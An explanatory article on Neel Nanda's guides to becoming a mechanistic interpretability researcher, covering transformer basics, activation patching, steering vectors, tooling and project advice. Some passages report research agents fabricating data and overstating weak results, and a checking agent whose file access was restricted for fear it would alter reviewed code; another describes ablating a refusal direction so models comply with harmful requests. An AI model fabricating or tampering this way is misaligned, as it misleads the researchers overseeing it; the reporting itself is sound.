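# Neel Nanda's Guides to Becoming a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher

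## What the guides are and the background they assume

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network works by examining the numbers stored in it and the numbers it computes while it runs. Neel Nanda, a researcher in this field, has written several guides for people who want to enter it. He worked with Chris Olah at the AI company Anthropic on the inner workings of transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models. By the time the podcast AXRP (2023) interviewed him, he was doing independent research and making teaching material. He now runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, according to his introduction on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He also supervises a group in MATS, a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers.

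Nanda's advice to beginners is spread over four texts. The earliest, *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites* (October 2022), is a short list of prerequisites that he wrote with Jess Smith. *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability* (the 2022 guide) followed that December, and the *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* (the quickstart) in January 2023. The longest and most recent is *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (the 2025 guide). All four are hard to follow without a rough picture of what goes on inside a transformer.

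### What a transformer does

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce a longer text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. This loop is usually called autoregressive prediction. The blog tutorial *From Zero to (Mechanistic) Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates it with a toy vocabulary of five tokens, far fewer than the tens of thousands in a real one.

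Inside the model, each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that Nanda still recommends for practice, the list has 768 entries. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 Small. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so each token's vector is a running total of its starting value and everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

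A layer has two kinds of parts. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another. The MLP (short for multilayer perceptron, a simple and much older kind of network) works on one position at a time. If x is the residual stream at some position when it enters a layer of GPT-2 Small, the twelve heads add their outputs first and the MLP then works on the sum:

x′ = x + h₁ + h₂ + … + h₁₂

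x″ = x′ + m(x′)

Here h₁ to h₁₂ are the outputs of the heads, m is the MLP, and the formulas leave out some rescaling. Suppose a text mentions Marie Curie, and the word "Marie" appears again a page later. "Curie" is now a good guess for the next token, but the evidence for it is a page back, and only attention heads can bring it to the current position. Nanda and Smith point out that in models like GPT-2, information doesn't move from later tokens to earlier ones, since the model's task is to predict what comes next. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into logits, which are scores for each token in the vocabulary, and then turns the logits into probabilities.

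Nearly everything in the guides depends on the difference between weights and activations. Weights are the numbers learned in training, and they stay the same for every prompt. GPT-2 Small has about 124 million of them. Activations are the numbers the model computes for each prompt, such as the residual stream or the output of an attention head. Editing an activation is a convenient way to test what it does, because the edit affects only a single run, whereas editing a weight changes the model for every input. In the quickstart, Nanda describes the field's core operation as loading a model, looking at its weights and activations, and intervening on them.

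Nanda and Smith think the need to understand the architecture in detail is probably the biggest difference between mechanistic interpretability and ordinary machine learning, where an engineer can often train and deploy a model as a black box. *How-to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, a weekend tutorial that came out of the MATS programme's winter 2022 cohort, also requires knowledge of the residual stream, attention layers, MLPs and logits.

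### Two definitions of the field

In the quickstart, Nanda defines mechanistic interpretability as reverse-engineering neural networks, by analogy with recovering a program's source code from its compiled binary. A compiled program runs, but hardly anyone can read its machine instructions. The weights of a trained network also work but are similarly hard to read, and nobody wrote them. On this definition, the researcher's job is to recover the algorithm from the weights to learn how the model works. The definition was common. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode.

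The 2025 guide defines mechanistic interpretability much more loosely. For Nanda, interpretability means understanding models, including why they behave as they do, and "mechanistic" means using their weights and activations to do so. Work can therefore qualify whether or not it recovers an algorithm. He concedes that the field has no consensus definition and offers this as his own working definition.

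Nanda's definition of mechanistic interpretability excludes two related kinds of work. One is black-box interpretability, which tries to understand a model from its inputs and outputs alone. The other uses a model's internals for something other than understanding, such as adding a vector to the activations to make the model more cheerful. Nanda thinks both are worthwhile, and the 2025 guide contains exercises or advice on each, so the definition doesn't determine what a beginner should learn. It does more to distinguish the field from most machine learning, which in his account neither looks inside models nor tries to explain them, and measures progress by whether a score goes up.

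The change affects what counts as a result. A linear probe, for example, is a simple classifier trained to read a concept, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. A probe that works shows that the information is present, but not how the model computed it or what the model does with it. It is therefore at best a first step under the quickstart's definition, but already counts as mechanistic interpretability under the 2025 one. In the discussion below the 2025 guide, one reader asked whether "mechanistic" did not require a causal explanation. The reply was that the meaning had drifted somewhat, and that whether work uses a model's internals and how rigorous it is are better treated as separate questions, with causal experiments as one strong form of rigour.

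The broader wording fits Nanda's loss of faith in complete reverse engineering. He and seven co-authors later made that loss of faith the starting point of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

### The guides in order

Nanda's index of his posts, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, dates the prerequisites guide to 24 October 2022. Nanda and Smith wrote it for people who find AI research intimidating. They believed that most such people wildly overestimate the skills they need. The guide is little more than an annotated list, with headings for mathematics, coding and machine learning, and it ends by advising readers to stop preparing and jump in once they finish the list. The first step of the 2022 guide, which came next, sends readers to this list to find out what they are missing.

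Nanda published the 2022 guide on 25 December, four days after a long explainer and glossary that he meant readers to keep open beside it. The guide is for people who have some idea of what the field is and have already decided to learn it. In a talk on *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, he described the audience as people who find the subject interesting and then ask what they should do. The goal is what he calls a decent baseline: the key concepts, a working intuition for transformers, enough familiarity with the tools to run quick experiments, a rough map of the literature, and a sense of what good evidence about a model's internals looks like.

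The first half of the 2022 guide has four steps towards that baseline, the last of which is optional. Each step has a success criterion, and readers who already meet it can skip the step. The second half describes three routes onward: replicating and extending a paper, attacking an open problem, or reading around the field. Nanda suggests the first as the default for readers who aren't drawn to either of the others. He edited the guide after publishing it in December 2022, since the text now online mentions LLaMA 7B, which Meta released in February 2023. Any given phrase may therefore be later than the date at the top.

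The quickstart, dated 31 January 2023, is a compressed version for participants in a weekend hackathon run by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation. Nanda says a weekend is too short to learn the prerequisites, so participants instead watch a one-hour video on transformers, skim a demonstration of his software library, copy it into an online notebook and choose a problem. They consult the teaching material only when they get stuck. The rest of the quickstart sorts open problems into six areas and notes what each requires. One area needs almost no coding and no real understanding of how transformers work. Nanda adds that spending the whole weekend learning also makes for a good hackathon.

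Nanda wrote the 2025 guide for more committed readers, who want to do research in the field and perhaps make a living from it. Apart from later notes, it was last updated on 2 September 2025. He assumes that readers know basic Python and the introductory ideas of machine learning. The guide has three stages: at most a month on the basics, two to four weeks of small throwaway projects, and then longer projects in sprints of a week or two. Nanda put his opinions on the state of the field in separate interludes between the stages, so that readers could ignore them and still use the practical advice. Later chapters, which have no counterpart in the earlier guides, cover writing up results, finding a mentor, applying for jobs and whether to do a PhD. The guide is also partly a recruitment notice, with a line at the top inviting readers to apply to Nanda's group at MATS and, in one version, a deadline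 of 23 December. A note dated 1 December 2025 directs readers to newer posts on his more pragmatic approach to research.

Nanda does not seem to have replaced the 2025 guide since. His latest posts on the forum LessWrong deal with research tools, experimental results and openings at Google DeepMind. The index on his own site stops at July 2023, so it omits the 2025 guide. Newcomers who start there will find the 2022 guide and the quickstart, but no notice that Nanda has since changed his mind about parts of them.

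### Learning by running experiments

Though the guides' audience has changed, Nanda has consistently held that people learn this field by running experiments on models. In the 2022 guide, he recommended that learners spend at least a third of their time writing code and playing with model internals. He also saw no sharp boundary between study and research. In his view, reading a paper properly means loading the model it describes and testing the basic claims, and someone who does that is already close to doing original work.

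By 2025 Nanda had replaced the proportion with a sequence, in which the learner should pick up the bare minimum as fast as possible and then learn everything else while doing research. Reading around the field was one of the three recommended routes in 2022 but is no longer a separate one. Nanda now lists reading for months before writing any code as a common mistake, especially among academics, and he warns learners not to wait until they feel finished with the basics, because they never will.

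The 2025 guide allows more hours than the 2022 guide, though. When a reader of the 2022 guide asked how long its four steps would take, Nanda reluctantly guessed 10 to 40 hours for machine learning, 10 to 20 for building a transformer, 10 to 20 for the tools and 5 to 20 for the field's main ideas. The total is 35 to 100 hours, and he said he was extremely uncertain about it. The month in the 2025 guide is a full working month, about 200 hours, and there was more to learn by then. The month is a limit, whereas the 2022 hours were a forecast that he preferred to keep out of the main text.

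His reasons are mostly practical. Training a large network can take days, but most experiments in this field use a network that someone else has already trained, and a simple experiment on a small model takes minutes. In one afternoon, a beginner can test several ideas and find out that they were wrong. According to the 2022 guide, a free online notebook is enough to study models up to the size of GPT-2 Medium, which has roughly 350 million weights. In the 2025 guide, he adds that a project helps with motivation and focus, because the learner knows what the next piece of theory is for and notices which pieces are missing.

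The argument based on low cost is now somewhat weaker, because the models Nanda recommended in 2025 are larger and he expects learners to outgrow free notebooks and rent a graphics processor. Experiments on these models still cost far less than training one, so the conclusion still holds, although renting the processor adds a small expense.

Nanda claims that early research teaches beginners better than longer study, but he doesn't compare beginners who took each approach. He relies on his considerable experience as a supervisor; his group has about 50 alumni, according to its MATS page. These alumni, however, were competitively selected and met with him weekly, and weekly meetings are a good way to find out early that an experiment makes no sense. The advice may well hold for other readers of the guides too, but most of them will be working alone, so the alumni are weaker evidence that it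 does.

The guides also rely heavily on Nanda's own videos, software, reading lists and papers. He opened the 2022 guide by apologising for linking mostly to things he had made, and explained that the field was young and few others were producing teaching material for it. This was fair, since as late as 2024 the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* found the most accessible introductions scattered across blogs and lists, and cited Nanda's among them. In 2025 he apologised again, explaining that he knows his own work best. This reason is weaker, since by then he was also recommending coding tutorials and literature reviews by other people. For readers who want another view of the field, he suggests in a footnote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey by many of the field's leading researchers, and *Interpretability Dreams*, an older essay from Anthropic.

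## Learning the basics and setting up the tools

The table lists the four steps of the 2022 guide, with Nanda's goal for each and his rough guesses at the hours needed.

| Step | What the learner should manage | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Write a small network (an MLP) in PyTorch and train it on MNIST | 10–40 |
| Transformers | Picture all the moving parts, and which kinds of algorithm a transformer can and can't carry out | 10–20 |
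| Tools | Work through the TransformerLens tutorial and understand 80% of the solutions | 10–20 |
| Concepts (optional) | Read through Nanda's explainer and have a rough idea of what 80% of its sections are about | 5–20 |

MNIST is a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and PyTorch is a Python library for building neural networks. A network that recognises the digits takes a few dozen lines of code. Nanda deliberately chose such an easy test because the learner only needs enough intuition at this point to keep learning. For transformers, Nanda and Smith had suggested coding and training a tiny GPT-2, and thought that anyone who could do it basically understood the architecture. In the quickstart, Nanda links to a template for writing GPT-2, with tests for the learner's code, and estimates that the work takes 2 to 8 hours.

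The 80% tests are lenient because learners mark their own work, and following a solution is much easier than writing one. Nanda asks for more in the 2025 guide, where learners should be able to code each core technique on a simple model and explain it correctly to a friend or a language model. They can look things up and get help with the code. He now allows more time, which also has to cover renting a graphics processor (GPU), calling language models from a program, and several techniques that the four steps did not require.

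### What the 2025 guide requires

Nanda ranks linear algebra far above any other mathematics. A concept in the residual stream is more likely to correspond to a direction, a weighted mixture of many vector entries, than to a single entry, which usually has no meaning on its own. A change of basis rewrites the vector in terms of such directions. Matrix rank matters because each attention head in GPT-2 Small works through only 64 dimensions, so it can carry only a small part of the 768-dimensional stream from one token to another. Nanda also recommends learning basic probability, information theory, optimisation and vector calculus, and generally advises against studying more mathematics except for fun.

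Learners then code a simple transformer from scratch and study four essential techniques:

- **Activation patching** copies an activation from one run of the model into another, to see whether it changes the output.
- **Linear probes** compute σ(w · x + b), where x is an activation, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ turns the result into the probability that the concept is present.
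- **Sparse autoencoders (SAEs)** are separate networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands: x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, with nearly all the f's at zero. The hope is that each direction d means something to a person. Nanda, who thinks less of SAEs than he once did, asks beginners only to use one that somebody else has trained.
- **Maximally activating examples** are the passages, out of a large body of text, on which a neuron or an SAE feature has its highest values. If all of them are about football, the feature may represent football, although its lower values can tell a different story.

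Steering vectors and direct logit attribution are optional. In direct logit attribution, a researcher calculates how much each head or MLP added to the score of a particular next token. This is possible, apart from some rescaling, because the residual stream is a sum.

For practice, Nanda sends learners to ARENA, a free set of coding tutorials whose interpretability chapters Callum McDougall wrote. He considers only chapter 1.2 essential, especially its first three sections, which cover tools, direct observation and patching. He also recommends chapter 1.4.1, on causal interventions, and calls chapter 1.3.2, on SAEs, worthwhile if the learner skims or skips its first section.

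Nanda advises putting very little effort into most papers and a lot into a few. He says learners should read at least one in full, which to him includes writing a summary and being able to explain what problem the paper was trying to solve.

### A first experiment in TransformerLens

Nanda created the Python library TransformerLens after he left Anthropic. In a note that accompanies the library, he recalls his frustration with open-source tools, which were good for using or training models but did little to expose their internals. TransformerLens names points inside the model, called hooks, where a researcher's own function can read or replace an activation.

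The program below does activation patching on two prompts that differ in one word. It uses the current TransformerLens interface, which the library's migration guide describes.

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
model.enable_compatibility_mode()

clean = "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave the bag to"
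corrupted = "When John and Mary went to the shop, Mary gave the bag to"

clean_logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(clean)
saved = cache["blocks.6.hook_in"]
corrupted_logits = model(corrupted)

def patch(activation, hook):
    activation = activation.clone()
    activation[:, 10] = saved[:, 10]    # position of the second name
    return activation

patched_logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    corrupted, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.6.hook_in", patch)])
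```

The program first loads GPT-2 Small. It runs the model on the clean prompt and stores the activations in a cache, then looks one up by its hook name. The name "blocks.6.hook_in" refers to the residual stream as it enters layer 6, counting from 0. The program also runs the corrupted prompt unchanged, for comparison. It then runs that prompt again with a hook that replaces the vector at the second name with the one from the clean run. (The name is at position 10 because the library puts a start marker at position 0.)

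The last step is to compare the outputs. "Mary" is the natural next word for the clean prompt and "John" for the corrupted one, so a suitable measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the measure is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.75

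Copying one vector restored three quarters of the difference between the two runs. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect on the measure, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1.

Researchers usually repeat this for every layer and position, which here means 168 short runs (12 layers times 14 tokens). Some of the scores are known in advance, so they are a good check for bugs. The two prompts are identical before the second name, and information doesn't flow backwards, so every score there must be 0. The second name is the only difference at the input to the first layer, so patching it there must give 1. In later layers, the high scores should move to the final word, because the model makes its prediction there and attention heads have to bring it the information.

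A high score shows that the vector carries information that affects the choice between "Mary" and "John". Like a probe, it doesn't show how the model computed that information. The method also misses everything the two prompts have in common, such as the information that a name should come next.

### A steering vector for happiness

One exercise in the 2025 guide combines several of these skills. The learner asks a language model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them all through a small model such as GPT-2 Small, and records the residual stream at a middle layer. The steering vector v is the mean activation on the happy prompts minus the mean on the sad ones. While the small model writes new text, a hook adds a multiple of v to its residual stream:

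x′ = x + c·v

Here x is the original activation and c is a coefficient the learner chooses. A language model then rates how happy the texts seem, and the score should go up with steering.

Suppose activations have two dimensions instead of 768, and there are two prompts of each kind. If the happy activations are (4, 1) and (2, 3), their mean is (3, 2). If the sad ones are (0, 2) and (2, 4), their mean is (1, 3). The steering vector is the difference, (2, −1). Adding it to an activation of (1, 1) gives (2, 0.5) with a coefficient of 0.5, and (9, −3) with a coefficient of 4. In the second case the addition is more than six times as long as the original vector, so it may erase most of what the model was computing. A very small coefficient may have no visible effect. Nanda calls the coefficient crucial and tells learners to try many values.

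He also tells them to leave out the first token of each prompt when they compute the means, because its activations are often abnormally large. Suppose one entry of the activation vector is 1,000 at the first token and near zero everywhere else, and the happy prompts are 10 tokens long and the sad ones 20. Averaging over all tokens gives about 100 for the happy prompts and 50 for the sad ones. This difference of 50 would be much larger than the steering vector above, though it reflects only the length of the prompts.

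The exercise is good because it takes a beginner through the whole cycle, from making data to measuring a result, in about an afternoon. But its measure can easily mislead, since a model that repeats "wonderful" forty times may get a high rating for happiness. The learner should therefore read the texts as well as the scores.

### Computers, models and libraries

The 2022 guide's free notebooks run on Google Colab, and Nanda told beginners not to waste time setting up anything else. He recommended small models. He thought GPT-J (6 billion weights) or LLaMA 7B (7 billion) was the largest reasonable choice, and he considered a model too big for one GPU a massive pain.

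In 2025, Nanda advised renting a GPU for longer-term use and noted that newer MacBook Pros and gaming computers can also run some models. By then his default for research was Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The models come in many sizes, and each can answer directly or write out its reasoning first. He prefers dense models, which use all their weights on every token, to mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights on each token but need memory for all of them. He also warns that open models differ in the formats they use for chat and reasoning, and that the wrong format can make a model slightly worse without any error message.

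Nanda suggested TransformerLens for models of up to about 9 billion weights and for more complex experiments, and nnsight for larger models. Storing 9 billion weights at two bytes each takes 18 gigabytes of memory. The nnsight library is a wrapper around standard Hugging Face software, which made it faster with big models. It also gives access to some models on its developers' machines, including one with 405 billion weights, which few beginners could run themselves.

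This division of labour is now out of date. Version 3 of TransformerLens was an early test release when Nanda mentioned it in September 2025, and Larson (2026) announced the finished version in *TransformerLens 3.0* on 17 April 2026. Older versions contained a rewritten copy of every type of model, so support for new models lagged behind the field and the copies could differ from the originals. Version 3 keeps the original Hugging Face code and attaches hooks to it, much as nnsight wraps existing code. It supported 9,000 models at its release, and TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models* later listed more than 15,000. In April it could not load a model across several GPUs, but the developers have since added this feature.

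Older tutorials use a loading command that adjusts the model's weights, for instance by merging some rescaling steps into neighbouring matrices. The new command leaves the weights as they are, so the same prompt can produce different internal numbers from those in the tutorial. The line with "enable_compatibility_mode" in the program above restores the old behaviour. The old hook names and loading command still work, but Larson intends to remove the command in the next major version.

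Faster tools now exist for the largest open models. One is vLLM-Lens, a plugin for software that companies use to serve language models quickly. *vLLM-Lens* reports that the plugin was about 45 times as fast as TransformerLens in a test that collected activations from a model with 30 billion weights while it wrote 1,000 texts. The developers ran the test on the cluster they had optimised the plugin for, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. They have also used it on a model with a trillion weights, spread over 16 high-end GPUs. But it gives access only to the residual stream, and its developers recommend TransformerLens or nnsight for some other uses. Speed isn't a problem for someone learning on GPT-2 Small.

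### Language models as tutors

The 2022 guide hardly mentions language models as an aid. In 2025 Nanda recommended using them throughout, because they often beat novices, though they struggle to beat experts. He told learners to pay for a good model if they could, and expected his section on them to go out of date quickly. The models he named, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, have since been superseded.

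Most of Nanda's method doesn't depend on which model the learner uses. He advises pasting the relevant paper or the library's source code into the conversation instead of relying on the model's training. After reading something, learners should summarise it in their own words and ask the model for corrections. They can also request coding exercises with blank functions to fill in and tests to run. To check facts, Nanda suggests asking for supporting quotations or giving one model's answer to another model. He thinks a point that appears independently in two models' answers is probably not invented. This check is useful but not very strong, because models are trained on much of the same text and can repeat the same misconception.

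Models also tend to praise whatever the user shows them, so Nanda suggests pretending that somebody else wrote it. A learner might say that a friend wrote this explanation of activation patching and will be offended by anything less than brutal honesty, which makes criticism the response that pleases the user. He recommends the same trick for drafts of papers, though he values language models there for feedback and brainstorming, not as authors. He says it probably won't work for finding holes in the argument for a hypothesis, but may be worth a try.

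When the aim is to learn, as in tutorials like ARENA, Nanda says learners should use a language model only in a browser and only as a tutor, and should not copy and paste its code. Later research mostly supports him. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several experiments. In the one closest to his case, by Shen and Tamkin, professional software engineers learned a new library. Those with AI help scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and were not significantly faster. The review also covers a study by Contractor and Reyes, which found that access to an AI assistant raised later unaided test scores. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked it to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access.

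People in both studies chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn. A similar doubt applies to the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026), where participants who had requested help did worse after losing it. Still, the results fit Nanda's distinction between using AI as a tutor and as a ghostwriter better than they fit the case for banning AI or for using it without restriction.

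### Language models as coders

Once learners start research projects, Nanda reverses his advice and considers it a mistake not to make language models a core part of writing code. He noticed his MATS scholars improve strikingly over six months and credits better models with a good part of it. His preferred tool in 2025 was Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, because it makes the AI's code easy to read. He found Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes and runs programs on its own, tempting but bad for learning and for refining an experiment step by step. He would use it for throwaway work and first drafts. He advises researchers to re-implement by hand any key experiment that an AI mostly wrote before they publish it.

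The agents of 2026 can do far more than write first drafts. In one large batch of work recorded in the TransformerLens development log, Claude Fable 5, a recent Anthropic model, co-wrote support for more than twenty types of model, with tests against the original code. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an agent that designs and runs its own experiments. Its explanations appeared competitive with those of human researchers on six published circuit analyses, though the paper warns that agreement with published results is a limited way to judge such a system. The cost has also fallen. Starting a research project often takes a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt, according to Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. Nanda's preference for Cursor over Claude Code is therefore outdated as general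 research advice, but it is still reasonable for someone who wants to read and understand each line.

Agents do change what a beginner has to be good at. The interpretability company Goodfire used them for several months in 2025 and found them biased towards optimism. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes an agent that made up data when a bug blocked the real experiment, weak results presented as a meaningful signal, and a bug that produced 100% accuracy and was mistaken for a breakthrough. Human checking had become the main bottleneck. Goodfire expected many of these faults to fade as models improved, but the TransformerLens log contains a milder case from 2026. A review found that the code for one type of model crashed in compatibility mode and the code for another gave slightly wrong numbers without warning. The automatic checks had missed both errors because the batch had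 run with the relevant comparison switched off.

A beginner who has worked through activation patching by hand knows that some scores must be exactly 0 or 1 and can ask an agent to show them, a check that someone who has only delegated the work may not think of. This is the best reason to keep Nanda's rule for the learning stage, even if the learner will rarely write such code by hand again.

His rule about re-implementing key experiments needs more revision, because it is meant to catch errors and a second agent can now do much of that work. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) presents a system built on Claude Code that re-runs interpretability research and checks whether the code supports the written claims. The developers had to restrict its file access after noticing a risk that it would alter the code under review, and they had a separate agent verify replications. A researcher working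 alone can do something similar by giving a fresh agent the description of the experiment but not the original code, then comparing the results. But both versions will repeat any mistake in the description, so the researcher still has to understand the experiment well enough to see whether it tests the claim.

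## Choosing and running first projects

A learner who has finished the tutorials can run the patching program above, but still needs a research question to apply it to. Nanda thinks coming up with good research ideas takes longer to learn than almost any other skill, so since December 2022 he has given beginners ready-made ideas.

### The three routes of the 2022 guide

Nanda's default suggestion for a first project was to build on a paper. A learner testing the paper's claims might start with the most suspicious one. Nanda also wanted learners to ask why each technique should reveal anything true about the model, and which examples looked cherry-picked. The usual first extension is to check whether the claims hold for a different model, which requires no original idea and is informative whether or not they hold.

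People who preferred an open problem could take one from *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts in which Nanda graded problems by difficulty. He told beginners to choose grade A or B, the easiest, because newcomers are very bad at judging what should be easy. Anyone who couldn't decide could pick five favourites, try each for a day or two and continue with the best. The small models he had in mind ranged from one layer to about 2 billion weights.

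For the remaining route, reading around the field, Nanda wanted learners to understand a few papers deeply and produce something, such as a talk or a notebook that replicates a paper's main claims. He advised anyone stuck on a route for several weeks to spend a few days on another.

The mistake Nanda saw most often in junior researchers was giving an elaborate explanation for something that had a simple one. In the earlier prompt, where John gives the bag to Mary, the model might work out who receives the bag, or it might just pick the name that has appeared only once. Adding the sentence "Mary was tired" before John hands over the bag helps distinguish the two explanations, because both names then appear twice. Nanda recommended making many small edits like this, chosen to try to disprove the hypothesis.

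### Projects for a weekend

The table lists the six areas of open problems that Nanda picked out for the hackathon.

| Area | What a participant does | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Learned features | Reads the texts that most activate a neuron, guesses what it responds to and tests the guess on new text | Almost no coding |
| Algorithmic problems | Trains a small model on a task such as modular addition and works out the algorithm it learned | Basic knowledge of transformers and TransformerLens |
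| Toy language models | Investigates a behaviour in a model with one to four layers | The same, and ideally having coded a transformer |
| Circuits in larger models | Looks for a new circuit, or for a known one in another model | For a known circuit, a good grasp of the original paper |
| Techniques and tools | Finds cases where a method fails, or automates a test | Varies widely |
| Superposition | Studies how networks represent more features than they have dimensions | For tiny networks, little knowledge of transformers |

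Nanda thought the algorithmic problems were the most likely to lead to a real understanding of a model, since the participant knows what the model is supposed to compute. He warned that it is easy to find something in tiny networks that doesn't apply to real ones. He has since advised against some of these areas for serious research, but he doesn't want beginners to worry about fashion or novelty in throwaway projects.

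### Mini-projects

Mini-projects, the second stage of the 2025 guide, take one to five days each. After each one, the learner spends at least an hour reviewing what went wrong and what to change.

Nanda divides research into four phases. In ideation, the researcher chooses a problem. In exploration, they investigate without a firm hypothesis until they know what to ask. In understanding, they test a specific hypothesis. In distillation, they turn the result into something other people can read and check. Newcomers tend to underestimate exploration, which in Nanda's experience often takes more than half of a project. They think they should always have a plan, and he tells them they don't need one as long as they are learning.

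Mini-projects are practice for exploration and understanding only. Nanda's reason is that people learn from feedback, and some skills get it much sooner than others:

- **Minutes to hours:** writing, running and debugging experiments, and interpreting a single result.
- **Days:** understanding the field's concepts, exploring without getting stuck, and writing up results.
- **Weeks:** deciding which experiment to do next, when to drop a project, and which ideas are bad before trying them.
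- **Months:** coming up with good ideas.

In a month, a beginner can debug dozens of experiments but may not find out whether one research idea was good. Nanda therefore tells beginners to first practise the skills that give fast feedback and to "cheat" on the slow ones, for instance by extending a paper or getting an idea from a mentor. This order makes sense, but fast feedback can be wrong, since a program that runs without errors may still compute the wrong thing. Nanda counts spotting subtle bugs among the slower skills.

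Some of Nanda's suggested projects test a hypothesis in a familiar area. *Geometry of Truth*, for example, studies how models represent true and false statements. A learner might rebuild its probes on a newer model and then look for cases where they fail. Other projects are mostly exploratory, such as trying as many methods as possible to find a secret word that a model has been trained to hide. Nanda tells learners to include some exploratory projects because most people are less familiar with that style.

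Nanda also gives rules for when to change approach or switch projects. In a mini-project, a learner who goes two hours without learning anything has reason to change approach, and after two or three dead ends can pick another problem. For later, longer projects, the limits are five hours before trying a different approach and two days before seriously considering a different project. An experiment that rules out an explanation counts as learning, so negative results needn't trigger these rules. A written log helps because it is hard to remember at the end of an afternoon whether you learned anything new.

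### Sprints

After a few weeks, the learner moves on to sprints of one or two weeks and also starts to practise ideation and distillation. Nanda suggests spending an hour writing down at least 20 ideas, then scoring each out of ten. A learner with a mentor can compare scores with them and ask about the largest disagreements. Someone without a mentor can read a paper's introduction, predict its methods and main results, then read on to check.

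Each sprint ends with another review, and the default is to move to a new project unless the current one is going very well. Beginners usually choose their first projects badly and then find them hard to abandon, so stopping by default corrects for a predictable mistake. This default also favours questions that give an encouraging answer within two weeks, which some good questions don't. Nanda shares a milder version of this worry and warns learners against switching so often that they never learn how to get unstuck. Abandoning a good question matters little for someone whose main aim is practice.

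### Extending the refusal result

Nanda's first suggestion for a mini-project is to extend *Refusal is mediated by a single direction*, a 2024 paper from his MATS group. The researchers found that one direction in the residual stream largely controlled whether a chat model refused a request. Models complied with harmful requests when the researchers removed this direction and refused harmless ones when they added it. Trying this on a model the paper didn't cover is easy, because the learner can reuse the original prompts. Extending it to a concept other than refusal is harder and requires new data.

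The learner runs harmful and harmless requests through the new model and subtracts one mean activation from the other, as in the happiness exercise. Dividing the difference by its length gives a direction r of length 1. The next step is to remove that direction from every activation x while the model answers:

x′ = x − (x · r) r

Suppose r is (0.6, 0.8) and x is (5, 0). Then x · r is 3, and subtracting 3r from x leaves (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along r. The learner then counts refusals on harmful requests they did not use to find r or choose the layer.

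Suppose the model normally refuses 95 out of 100 such requests, but only 10 after the edit. The drop may only mean that the edit broke the model. A program that detects refusals by counting phrases like "I'm sorry" will score gibberish as compliance, so the learner has to read the answers and check that the edited model can still handle ordinary questions.

Another possibility is that any edit would have worked. Nanda mentions RMU, a method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Its developers thought it relied on a meaningful steering vector, but later work found that a random vector did just as well, because the vector only had to be long enough to break the model. The learner should therefore try random directions too. When the edit removes a direction, though, it is easy to beat a random one. If the activations have 2,000 entries, a random direction accounts on average for only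 1/2,000 of an activation's squared length, so removing it changes very little. A tougher comparison is to remove a direction computed in the same way from two harmless sets of prompts, such as one about cooking and one about sport.

The two sets of requests may also differ in ways other than harm. If the harmful ones are mostly short commands and the harmless ones mostly long questions, r will partly reflect length or phrasing. The learner should then match the sets on both and repeat the experiment.

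A claim that the direction is useful needs a different baseline. Someone who wants a model to refuse more could just ask for this in the system prompt, the instructions given to a model before the user's message. Nanda says a steering method has to beat prompting, and that researchers should put comparable effort into both. Testing 20 coefficients for the vector but only one hastily written prompt would be unfair.

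The write-up should show answers to randomly selected requests, from before and after the edit, alongside any striking examples. Nanda also wants researchers to track which claims they made before seeing the data.

If the result holds up under these checks after two or three days, the mini-project is done. It will have confirmed something most researchers would have expected, which is fine for practice. If the edit has no effect, the learner can run the same code on a model from the original paper. A second failure suggests a bug, while success would suggest that the new model differs in a way that could be worth a sprint.

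Nanda tells researchers to be especially suspicious of exciting results, because most true results are not exciting. Suppose that 5% of exciting hypotheses and 50% of dull ones are true, and that an experiment supports 80% of true hypotheses and 10% of false ones. An exciting hypothesis that passes then has a chance of being true of

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%

The same calculation gives 89% for a dull one. The percentages are invented, but the gap remains as long as exciting hypotheses are less often true to begin with. Nanda applies the rule to his own work, and says he is sure that at least one paper he co-wrote in the past year or two is substantially false. He thinks better of people who publish a careful negative result than of those who oversell a positive one.

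### Engineering skills

Nanda tells beginners to avoid projects that need a lot of computing power. In the comments on the 2025 LessWrong guide, one reader agreed that this was sensible for people with little machine learning experience, but pointed out that it means they miss the experience of training models across several GPUs, which is difficult and teaches practical skills that companies badly want.

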